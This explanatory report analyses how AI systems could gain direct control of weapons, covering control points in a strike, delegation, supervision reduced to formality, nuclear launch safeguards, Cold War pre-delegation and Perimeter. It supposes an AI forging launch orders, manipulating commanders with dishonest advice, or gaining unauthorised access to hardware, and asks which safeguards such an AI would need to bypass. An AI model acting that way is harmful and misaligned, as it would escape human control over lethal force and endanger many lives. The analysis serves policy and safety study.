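# How AI Could Come to Control Weapons and Other Military Hardware Directly

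## What it means for an AI to control a weapon

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video and to steer missiles, and more recently to advise the officers who order attacks. An AI system has *direct control* of a weapon when it can start, stop or steer the weapon's physical effect without a person deciding to bring that effect about. Software that could keep an air defence battery from firing would have direct control of the battery, even if the software never launched anything. The definition also covers civilian hardware that can do serious harm, such as the valves of a chemical plant. An *actuator* is a device that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a launcher, motor, valve or fuze.

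An AI that persuades people to do what it wants may have great influence, but it does not control a weapon directly, because people still operate the hardware.

The software involved comes in two broad kinds. *Narrow AI* is trained for a single task, such as recognising vehicles, while *general-purpose AI*, the kind behind Claude and GPT, handles many tasks from written instructions. The Pentagon has used both. Its Project Maven, in operation since at least 2017, relies on computer vision, software that interprets images. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* relays an unnamed official's account that, during the campaign against Iran, staff gave a general-purpose generative model a list of possible targets to rank, and people reviewed the ranking before acting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic to build Claude into its systems, but according to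 CBS News the deal collapsed in a dispute over who had the final say on restrictions.

### One engagement from sensor to effect

Brady (2020), an American officer, describes an aircrew in the American-led campaign against Islamic State that found a column of vehicles it could lawfully attack. The nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres away. The crew still had to wait for ground staff hundreds of kilometres away, who passed on approval by satellite radio with detailed instructions to attack from the north and drop guided bombs one at a time, thirty seconds apart. The crew would be cleared to release only on the final run. Brady thinks this was far more control than the situation required. Because the control was so detailed, the example shows the parts of an attack unusually clearly.

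The US Department of Defense's targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides such an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Dividing it slightly more finely, into control points, makes it easier to see who or what controls each part. A *control point* is a place between the sensor and the physical effect where a person or machine can start, change or stop what happens.

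| Step | What happens | Who holds the control point in the convoy strike |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up a possible target | The aircrew, who choose where to look and what to report |
| Identify | Sensors confirm what the object is and where it is | The aircrew, who judge the vehicles a legitimate target |
| Decide | Staff check the target against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and choose a means of attack | The ground staff |
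| Authorise | Someone with the right to do so approves the attack, and the order goes out | The approving commander, and the controller who relays the approval |
| Arm | The weapon passes from a safe state to one in which it can work | The aircrew |
| Release | The weapon leaves the aircraft | The controller, who can withhold clearance, and the aircrew, who drop the bomb |
| Guide | The weapon steers to the target | The bomb's guidance unit, working from coordinates that people supplied |
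| Call off | Someone stops the attack | The controller or the aircrew until release; after that nobody, though the next bomb can stay on the aircraft |

Approval and release are separate permissions here, and one can be given without the other. Under the doctrine, commanders approve an engagement at the end of the "target" step, but the people who will carry out the order must still receive and understand it. They also keep checking the target's identity during the attack, in case a change would alter the decision. The attack can therefore be called off until near the end of the sequence.

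The number of people who share these points varies widely. The Department of Defense notes that one aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete the first five of the department's six steps alone, with much less coordination. But Watson (2026) observes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that the use of stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles has so far depended on deliberate targeting cycles and established command authorities.

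That may be changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

### Authority, access and the loop

*Authority* is permission to give an order, and *access* is the practical ability to operate the hardware. In the convoy strike, the commander who approved the attack had authority but could not drop a bomb. The aircrew had access and could have dropped one at any moment, but they had no permission to do so. Armed forces work hard to keep authority and access together. For example, some nuclear weapons have locks that prevent the people who hold them from using them until a proper order arrives.

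Soldiers make a related distinction between command and control. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled for talks with Chinese counterparts, defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. The people or systems that exercise control often act for a commander without having the commander's authority. Machines widen that gap, because any person or system that can send a launcher the right signal has access to it, regardless of authority.

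Most writing on the subject sorts weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, a person can only veto attacks. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part once the weapon is active. The campaign group Human Rights Watch published similar definitions in 2012, and lawyers still use them. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) repeats two of them word for word.

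The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. An autonomous system is also "operator-supervised" if operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches semi-autonomous to "in the loop" and operator-supervised to "on the loop". The match is loose because the Pentagon's term "autonomous" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within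 90 days.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase without an agreed definition, and sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own. It does not require a human in the loop, although people often say that American policy does. Horowitz calls this requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, come close to asserting it in *Losing the Loop* (2026) when they write that the directive mandates human involvement in all engagements.

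Another weakness of the loop terms is that each puts one label on a whole weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into, which may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Asking which control points the machine holds at a given moment, and how it came to hold them, is more informative.

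### How a machine comes to hold a control point

An AI ordinarily gains control of a weapon by *delegation*, when an armed force deliberately hands control over. Commanders have always delegated to one another to act faster, and US doctrine recommends giving lower headquarters the authority to strike fleeting targets. Armed forces delegate to machines for the same reason. Delegation also leaves a record, because somebody has to agree to it. Under the Department of Defense's directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

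An armed force can also choose not to delegate a task that a machine could do. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator only supervising. But in the field, the operator still made the final decision on each target, according to Just Security's account of a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. That limit is a policy, which can change without any change to the drone. The new targeting doctrine may be such a change. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a summary of the Bloomberg report by the software firm SoftwareSeni, describes commanders moving from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. The Pentagon has not released the text, so this reading is secondhand.

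A machine can also acquire a control point that nobody meant to give it, because *human supervision has become a formality*. A person still officially makes the decision but lacks the time or information to decide otherwise. Annett and Giordano describe how software takes over sorting and ranking information, the pace quickens, and the person who used to make the decision ends up supervising it, while keeping formal authority. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the Middle East, who promised in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can cut work of hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but that speed makes the promise harder to keep. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on target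 recommendations that he must answer for but cannot fully audit. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised the same worry about whether humans can check AI targeting.

The remaining way is *unauthorised access*, in which an AI, or someone using it, gains the practical ability to operate the hardware without permission. The Pentagon requires tamper protection and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that "unauthorized parties" could do by interfering with a weapon. It seems to have human enemies in mind, since its list of causes of failure includes enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain, but the wording doesn't exclude a software intruder.

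### Four test cases

The first example is a *homing missile after launch*. A pilot selects an enemy aircraft, fires and turns away, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. The pilot has delegated guidance to the missile, but this is not direct control, because a person decided to bring about this effect on this target. The Department of Defense likewise classifies "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

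Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definitions leave it unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. The longer and wider the swarm searches, the less of the outcome any person has decided, and at some point the AI goes from guiding the weapons to controlling them directly.

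*A gun that fires at anything fast and incoming* has direct control. Its radar detects an object, its software checks speed and course, and it shoots. The person who switches it on chooses a rule, which the software then applies to targets that the person has never seen and may not have imagined. The Pentagon's definitions support this distinction, since they don't count a general class of target as a specific group that an operator has selected. The gun still has direct control if a supervisor can stop it, because it can fire without a decision from the supervisor.

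The objection still has some force, and it shows how little direct control can involve. The gun needs no AI. The Pentagon exempts supervised defences of this sort from senior review when they protect people on bases and ships against sudden or massed attack, provided that the targets are objects and not people. AI widens the range of things that can trigger such a weapon to include movement, which is a much looser trigger than a missile's speed and course. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose, that America's adversaries are developing weapons that use AI-equipped sensors to detect movement and then fire automatically.

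Suppose an AI system sends *a forged order that a crew obeys*. The crew believe the order is genuine and fire. People armed and released the weapon, so on a strict reading of the definition this is not direct control. But nobody persuaded them that the strike was a good idea. Military crews carry out valid orders without reconsidering the decision behind them, and a crew that checks only whether an order is valid works much like a relay in a circuit, because the right input produces the effect. The AI has no access to the launcher, but it can use the crew's access by faking authority.

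The case is therefore borderline, and whether it counts as direct control depends on how much discretion the crew have. If they compare the order with what they can see and are allowed to query it, they make their own decision, and the forger has to deceive them about what is happening. The forger comes close to direct control when the crew have no such discretion.

An adviser who talks a general into a strike does not control the weapon, because the general holds the authority, hears the argument and could refuse. This is true even if the adviser is an AI and its argument is dishonest. But if the general has only the AI's information and a few seconds to respond, approval is a formality and the AI in effect controls the weapon.

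Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that advisory AI systems can shape lethal decisions, yet escape rules written for autonomous weapons because they don't carry out those decisions themselves. In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives proposed to close part of that gap. Their plan would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

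### Why the distinction matters

Safeguards against persuasion act on people, while safeguards against direct control act on equipment and procedure. An armed force can protect officers from persuasion by training them to doubt software output, giving them a second source of information, or requiring a colleague's agreement. To prevent direct control, it can use locks, codes that prove an order is genuine, a switch that cuts the power, and limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. The Department of Defense asks for limits on time and place, and wants a weapon that cannot stay within them to break off the engagement or seek further input from its operator.

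Technical safeguards and human judgement cannot replace each other. A sceptical general cannot stop a gun that fires without human approval, and a lock on a launcher does not help once the person with the key has been persuaded to open it. Protecting against forged orders requires both a code that the forger cannot copy and a crew allowed to question the orders they receive. Anyone who argues that an AI could seize military force has to show which of these barriers it would get past, and a model's persuasiveness is little evidence that it could bypass the technical safeguards.

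## The always/never requirement in nuclear launch control

Nuclear weapons have more barriers between an order and its effect than any other weapon, and governments have been adding, removing and arguing over those barriers since 1945. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist and former National Security Council official, calls this the always/never problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) links it to the balance between *positive control*, the measures that make sure an authorised launch goes ahead, and *negative control*, the measures that prevent any other launch.

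Nuclear command, control and communications (*NC3*) covers the people and systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They have to keep working during and after an attack on the country.

### Why each half gets in the way of the other

Arceneaux (2021) explains in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that "always" requires reliability. Enough weapons, leaders and communication links must survive an enemy's first strike for the country to hit back. The threat to reliability that planners fear most is *decapitation*, an attack that kills the leadership or cuts it off from its forces. "Never" requires protection against accidents and unauthorized use. The unauthorized user may be a rogue officer, or a loyal one whose position is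 about to fall and who fires to keep the enemy from capturing the weapons.

The always and never requirements conflict when a country decides how to store its warheads. A country that fears a surprise attack can keep them mounted on missiles so that it can respond quickly, but then a mistaken or disobedient crew needs only a few steps to launch. If it keeps the warheads in pieces at different sites, such a crew can do little harm, but an enemy has more time to destroy the weapons before anyone assembles them.

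Simple arithmetic shows how far the two requirements conflict. Suppose each officer who can launch has a 90% chance of surviving an attack and staying in contact, and a 1% chance of launching wrongly (both numbers are invented).

| Who can launch | A proper order succeeds | A wrongful launch occurs |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 90% | 1% |
| Two officers, who must both act | 81% | 0.01% |
| Two officers, either of whom can act alone | 99% | about 2% |
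| Three officers, any two of whom must act together | about 97% | about 0.03% |

With two officers, the planner can better meet the "always" requirement only by meeting the "never" requirement less well, and vice versa. Adding a third officer gives a better result on both than a single officer could, so a state that can afford more people and communication links can ease the conflict. But these figures assume that the officers fail independently. One bomb may kill all three, and a forged order good enough to fool one of them will probably fool the rest.

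Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add the requirement that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than other arms. The first safeguard in the United States was to keep the bombs away from the armed forces, and a 1946 law gave custody of them to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could detonate it. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes President Truman's remark in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

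Civilian custody of nuclear weapons had few military drawbacks at the time. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, and American bomber forces needed 40 to 45 days to prepare for war anyway. By 1957 they needed two hours, and keeping the weapons in civilian custody would have lost most of the time saved.

### Safeguards that travel with the weapon

Once military crews held weapons that were ready to use, the safeguards had to travel with the weapons. The table uses the control points from the convoy strike described earlier, and its last column shows how each safeguard makes the "always" requirement harder to meet.

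| Safeguard | Control point it protects | What it rests on | Cost to "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Arm | Cryptography, built into hardware | A crew without the code cannot fire, even under attack |
| Authentication of orders | Authorise | Cryptography and procedure | A crew will ignore a genuine order that it cannot verify |
| Two-person rule | Arm and release | People | Losing one person can stop a launch |
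| Personnel screening | Every point that a person holds | People | Trained staff leave duty |
| Fail-safe warhead design | Arm | Physics | More parts must work correctly |
| Separate storage | Arm | Physical distance | Assembly takes time |

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Soldiers can guard the weapon, move it and mount it on a missile, but they can't detonate it without the right code. Feaver and Geers describe such locks as separating possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. The locks let a government spread its weapons out in a crisis, which makes them harder to destroy, while keeping the decision to use them to itself.

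The lock constrains only people who lack the code. Arceneaux points out that a state may fit locks on all its weapons and still leave local commanders free to fire, if its rules let them open the locks themselves. Anyone assessing a lock therefore has to know who holds the codes and when in a crisis they receive them.

*Authentication* protects the order on its way to the people who carry it out. The sender and recipients share secret material in advance, and the recipients use it to check that a message came from someone entitled to send it. This check cannot show that the order is wise or that the events that prompted it really happened.

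The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. Each person must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. The rule also depends on *personnel screening*, because two unreliable people are a poor check on each other. Screening covers background, health and behaviour, and continues throughout the posting so that supervisors can take someone off duty after a bereavement or a drinking problem as well as a breach of security.

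To guard against accidents, warhead designers try to ensure that fire, impact or a faulty component leaves the warhead unable to produce a nuclear explosion. This safeguard depends less on information than the others do, because a forged message that might deceive a crew has no effect on how a warhead responds to a fire.

A command system that fails safe can leave a state unable to retaliate. If an attack destroys the leadership of a state that keeps tight central control, its crews will probably not fire. This satisfies the "never" requirement, but for a government that relies on the threat of retaliation, it means an enemy could disarm the country by killing a few people. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that some states cannot risk letting their force "fail impotent" in this way.

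This worry helps explain why locks spread slowly. According to Knight-Boyle, the US Department of Defense did not finish fitting coded controls to its submarine-launched missiles until 1997. Until then, submarine crews who had lost contact with their leaders had the technical ability to launch. Submarines are the weapons most likely to survive an attack because they are hard to find, but they are also hard to reach by radio and so the most likely to miss an order.

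Britain declined American lock technology and relied on the professionalism of its forces (Arceneaux, 2023, *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*). Pakistan refused a similar offer because it suspected that the United States would build in a way to disable Pakistan's weapons. That suspicion makes sense, since anyone who can disable a weapon partly controls it. Pakistan later developed its own locks, which it may be able to bypass in a crisis.

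### From the president to the launch crew

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as *sole authority*. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle thinks it owes more to policy and tradition. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the detailed orders for the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman had little to do with them. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the chief of staff wrote that no further bomb was to be dropped on Japan "without express authority from the President". The National Security Council made the principle formal policy in 1948.

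Truman took sole power to order the use of nuclear weapons in order to restrain his generals. Defenders of this arrangement now mostly argue that one person can decide quickly. The historian Alex Wellerstein discusses a second argument in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019). If several leaders had to agree, an enemy might hope to paralyse the system by killing one of them. This is an "always" argument, and its odd result is that the two-person rule governs the people who handle the weapons but not the person who orders their use.

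Most of the work behind a launch order happens long before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more specific instructions, and military planners match weapons to targets. Lawyers check whether the options comply with the law of armed conflict. The approved options go into a book that stays near the president. Planners at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, keep revising the options as targets change.

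After a warning of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who describe the threat and explain the options. He may choose a prepared plan or, if there is time, ask for a new one. He then proves his identity with codes unique to him, reportedly printed on a card he carries. The order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which prepares the forces to carry it out.

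Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to respond before the warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to assess the information and decide. The president could also wait, since some submarines and bombers would probably survive, and the Congressional Research Service points out that even during the Cold War a massive and immediate response was only one option. The time limit therefore applies only if the president wants to be able to respond before the warheads land. It does not apply if the United States uses nuclear weapons first, though the president still needs nobody's agreement to do so.

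General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a president's nuclear launch order, not in the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications. Members of the armed forces must obey legal orders from a competent authority and may question illegal ones. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to refusal.

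Wellerstein is less reassured. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, confirmed that a determined president could bypass the secretary, who some people had assumed could refuse to pass on a reckless order. At a Senate hearing in 2017, the hope was instead that the head of Strategic Command could refuse. Wellerstein concluded from the testimony that the armed forces had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted. He also doubts that the order would be obviously insane. It is easier to imagine a president using bad judgement in a real crisis, encouraged by belligerent advisers, and an officer would find that order much harder to defy.

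The crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers are at the end of the chain and receive the order as a coded message. They can check that the message is authentic and complete and that it applies to them, and under the two-person rule they can check each other. They cannot check whether an enemy attack is really under way, what the president heard before he decided, or whether he was fit to decide. Lawyers reviewed the plan months or years earlier, and the crews cannot repeat that review.

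The authorities designed the job this way. Crews who each made up their own minds about nuclear war would satisfy neither half of the requirement, and Wellerstein reads Air Force doctrine as leaving such decisions entirely to the president. Launch crews are therefore similar to the obedient crew in the earlier example of a forged order, so most of the protection against a bad order must come from the steps before it reaches them.

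### When leaders hand over the ability to launch

Other nuclear states have reached different compromises. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), on which most later work builds, distinguishes two types of command system. Under *assertive control*, political leaders tightly control both the decision and the weapons. Under *delegative control*, the officers who hold the weapons can also use them independently. Assertive control makes unauthorised use harder but decapitation easier, while delegative control has the opposite effects.

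Arceneaux considers this division incomplete because every state must eventually hand its weapons to the soldiers who will fire them, and he thinks it is more useful to ask when. He keeps "delegative" for states whose crews can launch in peacetime and "assertive" for states that withhold that ability until late in a crisis, typically after heavy conventional fighting. Between them he places *conditional control*, under which leaders control launch ability tightly in peacetime and loosen that control early in a crisis. He classifies states by whether officers are *able* to launch, whatever their orders allow, which applies the distinction between access and authority to whole arsenals.

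Conditional control is a compromise that can become dangerous in a crisis. The government moves warheads to their missiles and gives officers the means to use them when tension is rising and information is poor. An enemy who sees the movement may mistake a defensive precaution for preparations to attack, and strike first.

Arceneaux explains a state's choice by the threats it faces. A neighbour with much stronger conventional forces pushes leaders to delegate, because officers who can fire quickly make even a limited invasion risky. During the Cold War, France therefore gave its First Army short-range nuclear weapons and the ability to use them. Leaders who fear a coup or rebellion have reason to keep control of the weapons themselves. A government facing both dangers is likely to choose conditional control. Where neither danger is serious, the outcome depends on how much independence the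 armed forces have, since officers generally prefer arrangements that leave them free to act.

He classes Russia and North Korea as conditional and China as assertive. In Russia, authorising use involves the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, so more people take part at the top than in the United States. He expects Russia to move warheads out of central storage and remove their locks early in a crisis. This description fits Russia's shorter-range weapons better than its long-range missiles, some of which are already armed and ready to fire. He finds no evidence of locks in North Korea, and infers early delegation of launch authority largely from the regime's stated interest in striking first.

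In China, the Central Military Commission commands the missile force directly. Warheads are kept apart from missiles, and a political officer releases them only on instructions from the top leadership. Arceneaux considers this the least dangerous arrangement in a crisis, although it leaves China more exposed to a first strike. His account, from early 2023, describes China's historical practice. The Pentagon has interpreted China's construction of missile silos as a sign that it is interested in launching on warning of an attack, which would be difficult with warheads stored far from the missiles.

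The evidence for all these classifications is thin. Governments keep their launch procedures secret, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that researchers often infer a state's command system from its broader nuclear strategy. Arceneaux improves on this for India and Pakistan by interviewing political and military figures there, but outsiders are mostly guessing about North Korea.

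### Pre-delegation in the Cold War

The United States has released more documents than any other nuclear state, and they show that it prioritised "always" over "never" for a long period. It did so through *pre-delegation*, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if certain conditions arise.

President Eisenhower delegated some authority to use nuclear weapons because, in the mid-1950s, the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way of sending nuclear orders to its forces. At a meeting in February 1956, he asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon he had. In April he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that also let certain commanders respond with nuclear weapons to a major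 attack when they could not reach the president or had no time to try.

Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, as many as seven senior commanders held some authority of this kind, according to Feaver and Geers. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked the secretary of defense to make sure every commander understood them the same way. He had reason to worry. In 1957, General Curtis LeMay, who led the bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which would have been a first strike based on his own reading of Soviet intentions.

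Feaver and Geers make a serious case for pre-delegation. Waiting for the legal line of succession to produce a new president could take too long, and few of the people in that line would know how to run a nuclear war. Passing command automatically down the military hierarchy would be legally doubtful, and could leave several people acting as president at once if communications failed and then recovered. Pre-delegation gives commanders a legal order in advance, on terms the president chooses. It also costs next to nothing, whereas a communication network that could survive every conceivable attack would be prohibitively expensive.

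But the policy cannot work alongside safeguards that require a code from above. It is meant to allow a launch when nobody above can be reached, so the commander must already have everything needed to give a valid order. Feaver and Geers conclude that he must also be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. Authentication then protects the crews against outsiders and junior officers, but not against him, so the "never" requirement depends on his integrity.

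They find the case for pre-delegation stronger with defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers. These must be used quickly to be useful, and a mistaken detonation over North America would be less likely to start a general war than one on Soviet soil. But pre-delegation also covered offensive weapons. Under standing orders code-named Furtherance, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had taken no part in the attack.

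McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in January 1961 that an officer who lost contact with the president during a major Soviet operation might start a nuclear war on his own, but Kennedy left the instructions in place. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing Furtherance, and he agreed. The revised orders allowed separate responses to the Soviet Union and China, and permitted only conventional weapons in response to a conventional attack.

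Successive governments then narrowed the delegated powers further. Knight-Boyle thinks the last of these ended in 1992, when the commander responsible for North American air defence lost a tightly restricted authority to use low-yield weapons. Feaver and Geers say the public does not know whether any pre-delegation remains. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually concluded that the risks of delegation outweighed the benefits.

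Officials had also gained better alternatives. Early warning and the links between the president and the forces had improved, so commanders needed less independence to respond in time. Spending on communications had eased the conflict between "always" and "never", much as the third officer does in the arithmetic above.

### Splitting access

The safeguards and the launch chain share the principle that no single *node* should hold enough access to use a weapon. A node is any person or machine in a command network that receives orders and passes them on or carries them out. The American president has complete authority but cannot fire a missile himself, and the crew who control the missile need a valid order and each other's cooperation. Pre-delegation departed from this principle by giving one commander both the authority and the means to convince everyone below him.

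The principle applies equally to machines. Software that relays an order or checks that it is genuine has only its position's share of the access, as long as the other positions remain separate. Replacing one member of a two-person crew with a program would still leave a second check, but replacing both with copies of the same program would leave something much closer to a single check, because an input that misled one copy would very probably mislead the other.

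## Machines in the nuclear warning and launch chain

Computers have helped run American nuclear command almost from the start. In the 1950s the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. Missile-detection radars soon followed, and they automatically filtered out clutter, which operators could not do unaided. By the 1970s warning satellites could recognise a missile's exhaust by its infrared signature. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) treats these systems as forerunners of today's proposals to use AI in NC3.

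None of them could launch anything. How much control a machine in NC3 has depends on whether it warns, advises, transmits orders or launches.

A machine *warns* when it detects and reports a possible attack, and it *advises* when it proposes targets or predicts how an enemy will respond. Neither job gives the machine direct control as long as the people who receive the warning or advice have the means and time to check it.

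A machine that *transmits* carries orders to the forces and may help authenticate them. It does not control those forces if it only relays genuine orders. But software that can withhold a valid order from a submarine has direct control over that submarine's missiles, and software that can forge an order comes close to direct control if the crew have no discretion over whether to obey.

A machine that *launches* nuclear weapons does so when certain conditions hold. Like the automatic gun described earlier, it has direct control even if a president switched it on.

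### Three false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, data simulating a large Soviet missile attack got into the live warning system. The attack appeared on screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on higher alert, and interceptors and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the radar sites and checked the satellite data directly, and found no sign of a launch. The alarm was over within minutes.

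Seven months later, early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The warning officers in Colorado saw no missiles on their own sensors. The same fault caused another alarm three days later, and technicians traced both alarms to a failed chip in the equipment that sent out warning messages. The system constantly sent routine messages with a zero in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip had been replacing the zero with other digits.

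The sensors worked properly both times. The errors arose in the computers and links that turned sensor data into a picture for commanders, and officers caught them because they could check the sensor data directly. In the terms used for the convoy strike, people held the "identify" control point and had an independent way to exercise it. Neither alarm reached the point of a presidential decision, but both set forces moving, which an enemy might have misread.

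The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. A new satellite system reported a handful of incoming American missiles, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says he decided not to pass the warning up the chain. Petrov later said he did telephone his superiors, but told them it was a malfunction. The effect on the "identify" control point was the same in either case.

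Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. Petrov relied partly on his belief that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with so few missiles, a consideration that was not built into the satellite software.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report from Petrov could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation, a more cautious claim than the common one that he saved the world. His superiors would still have had to believe the report and act on it, and the radars would soon have failed to find any missiles. The case is better evidence for the value of having a sceptical person between the sensor and the leadership than for how close the Soviet Union came to launching. It also shows how much depended on one officer's temperament, since someone equally sceptical of a true warning would have made his country fail the "always" half of the requirement.

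### Perimeter

All three alarms involved warning systems. The Soviet Union also built a system, known as *Perimeter* or Dead Hand, that took over part of the work of authorising a launch. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike had killed the Soviet leadership.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated the system, it monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official could then launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and, in flight, broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

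This was a form of pre-delegation. Eisenhower's commanders were to judge for themselves whether they had lost contact with the president, whereas in Perimeter a machine made that judgement. The machine therefore controlled the "detect" and "identify" control points and the switch that passed on authority. People controlled two other points, since the leadership or the General Staff had to turn the system on and whoever was in the bunker had to act at the end.

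Historians broadly agree that the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter in the 1980s and that the deployed version kept people in the bunker. They know much less about how free those people were to decide whether to launch. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, maintained that the decision remained with them. Other former officials described a fully automatic version, though some said that the leadership had considered and rejected it. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the system is "semi-autonomous" and may still be active in some form.

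Deep underground, with the leadership silent, the bunker crew would have had almost no information except what the system gave them. They could still have stopped a mistaken launch if their instructions let them wait or try to reach somebody else. But if they were instructed to launch whenever the system's conditions held, they would have been much like the obedient crew who receive a forged order. Outsiders have not seen those instructions, so we can learn little from the crew's formal role alone.

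Yarynich also thought that the system made war less likely, because a leader who trusted it to avenge him could wait to see whether bombs fell instead of rushing to launch on an uncertain warning. The argument has some merit, since Perimeter responded to nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a flash on a satellite image. But it depends on the leader trusting the machine, and on the machine staying off except in a crisis.

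### Where AI is going into NC3

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He is a retired American general who once ran Project Maven, so his view carries some weight. But it fits poorly with testimony he quotes. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same statement, which Hays quotes at greater length, Cotton spoke of opportunities to move towards adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture".

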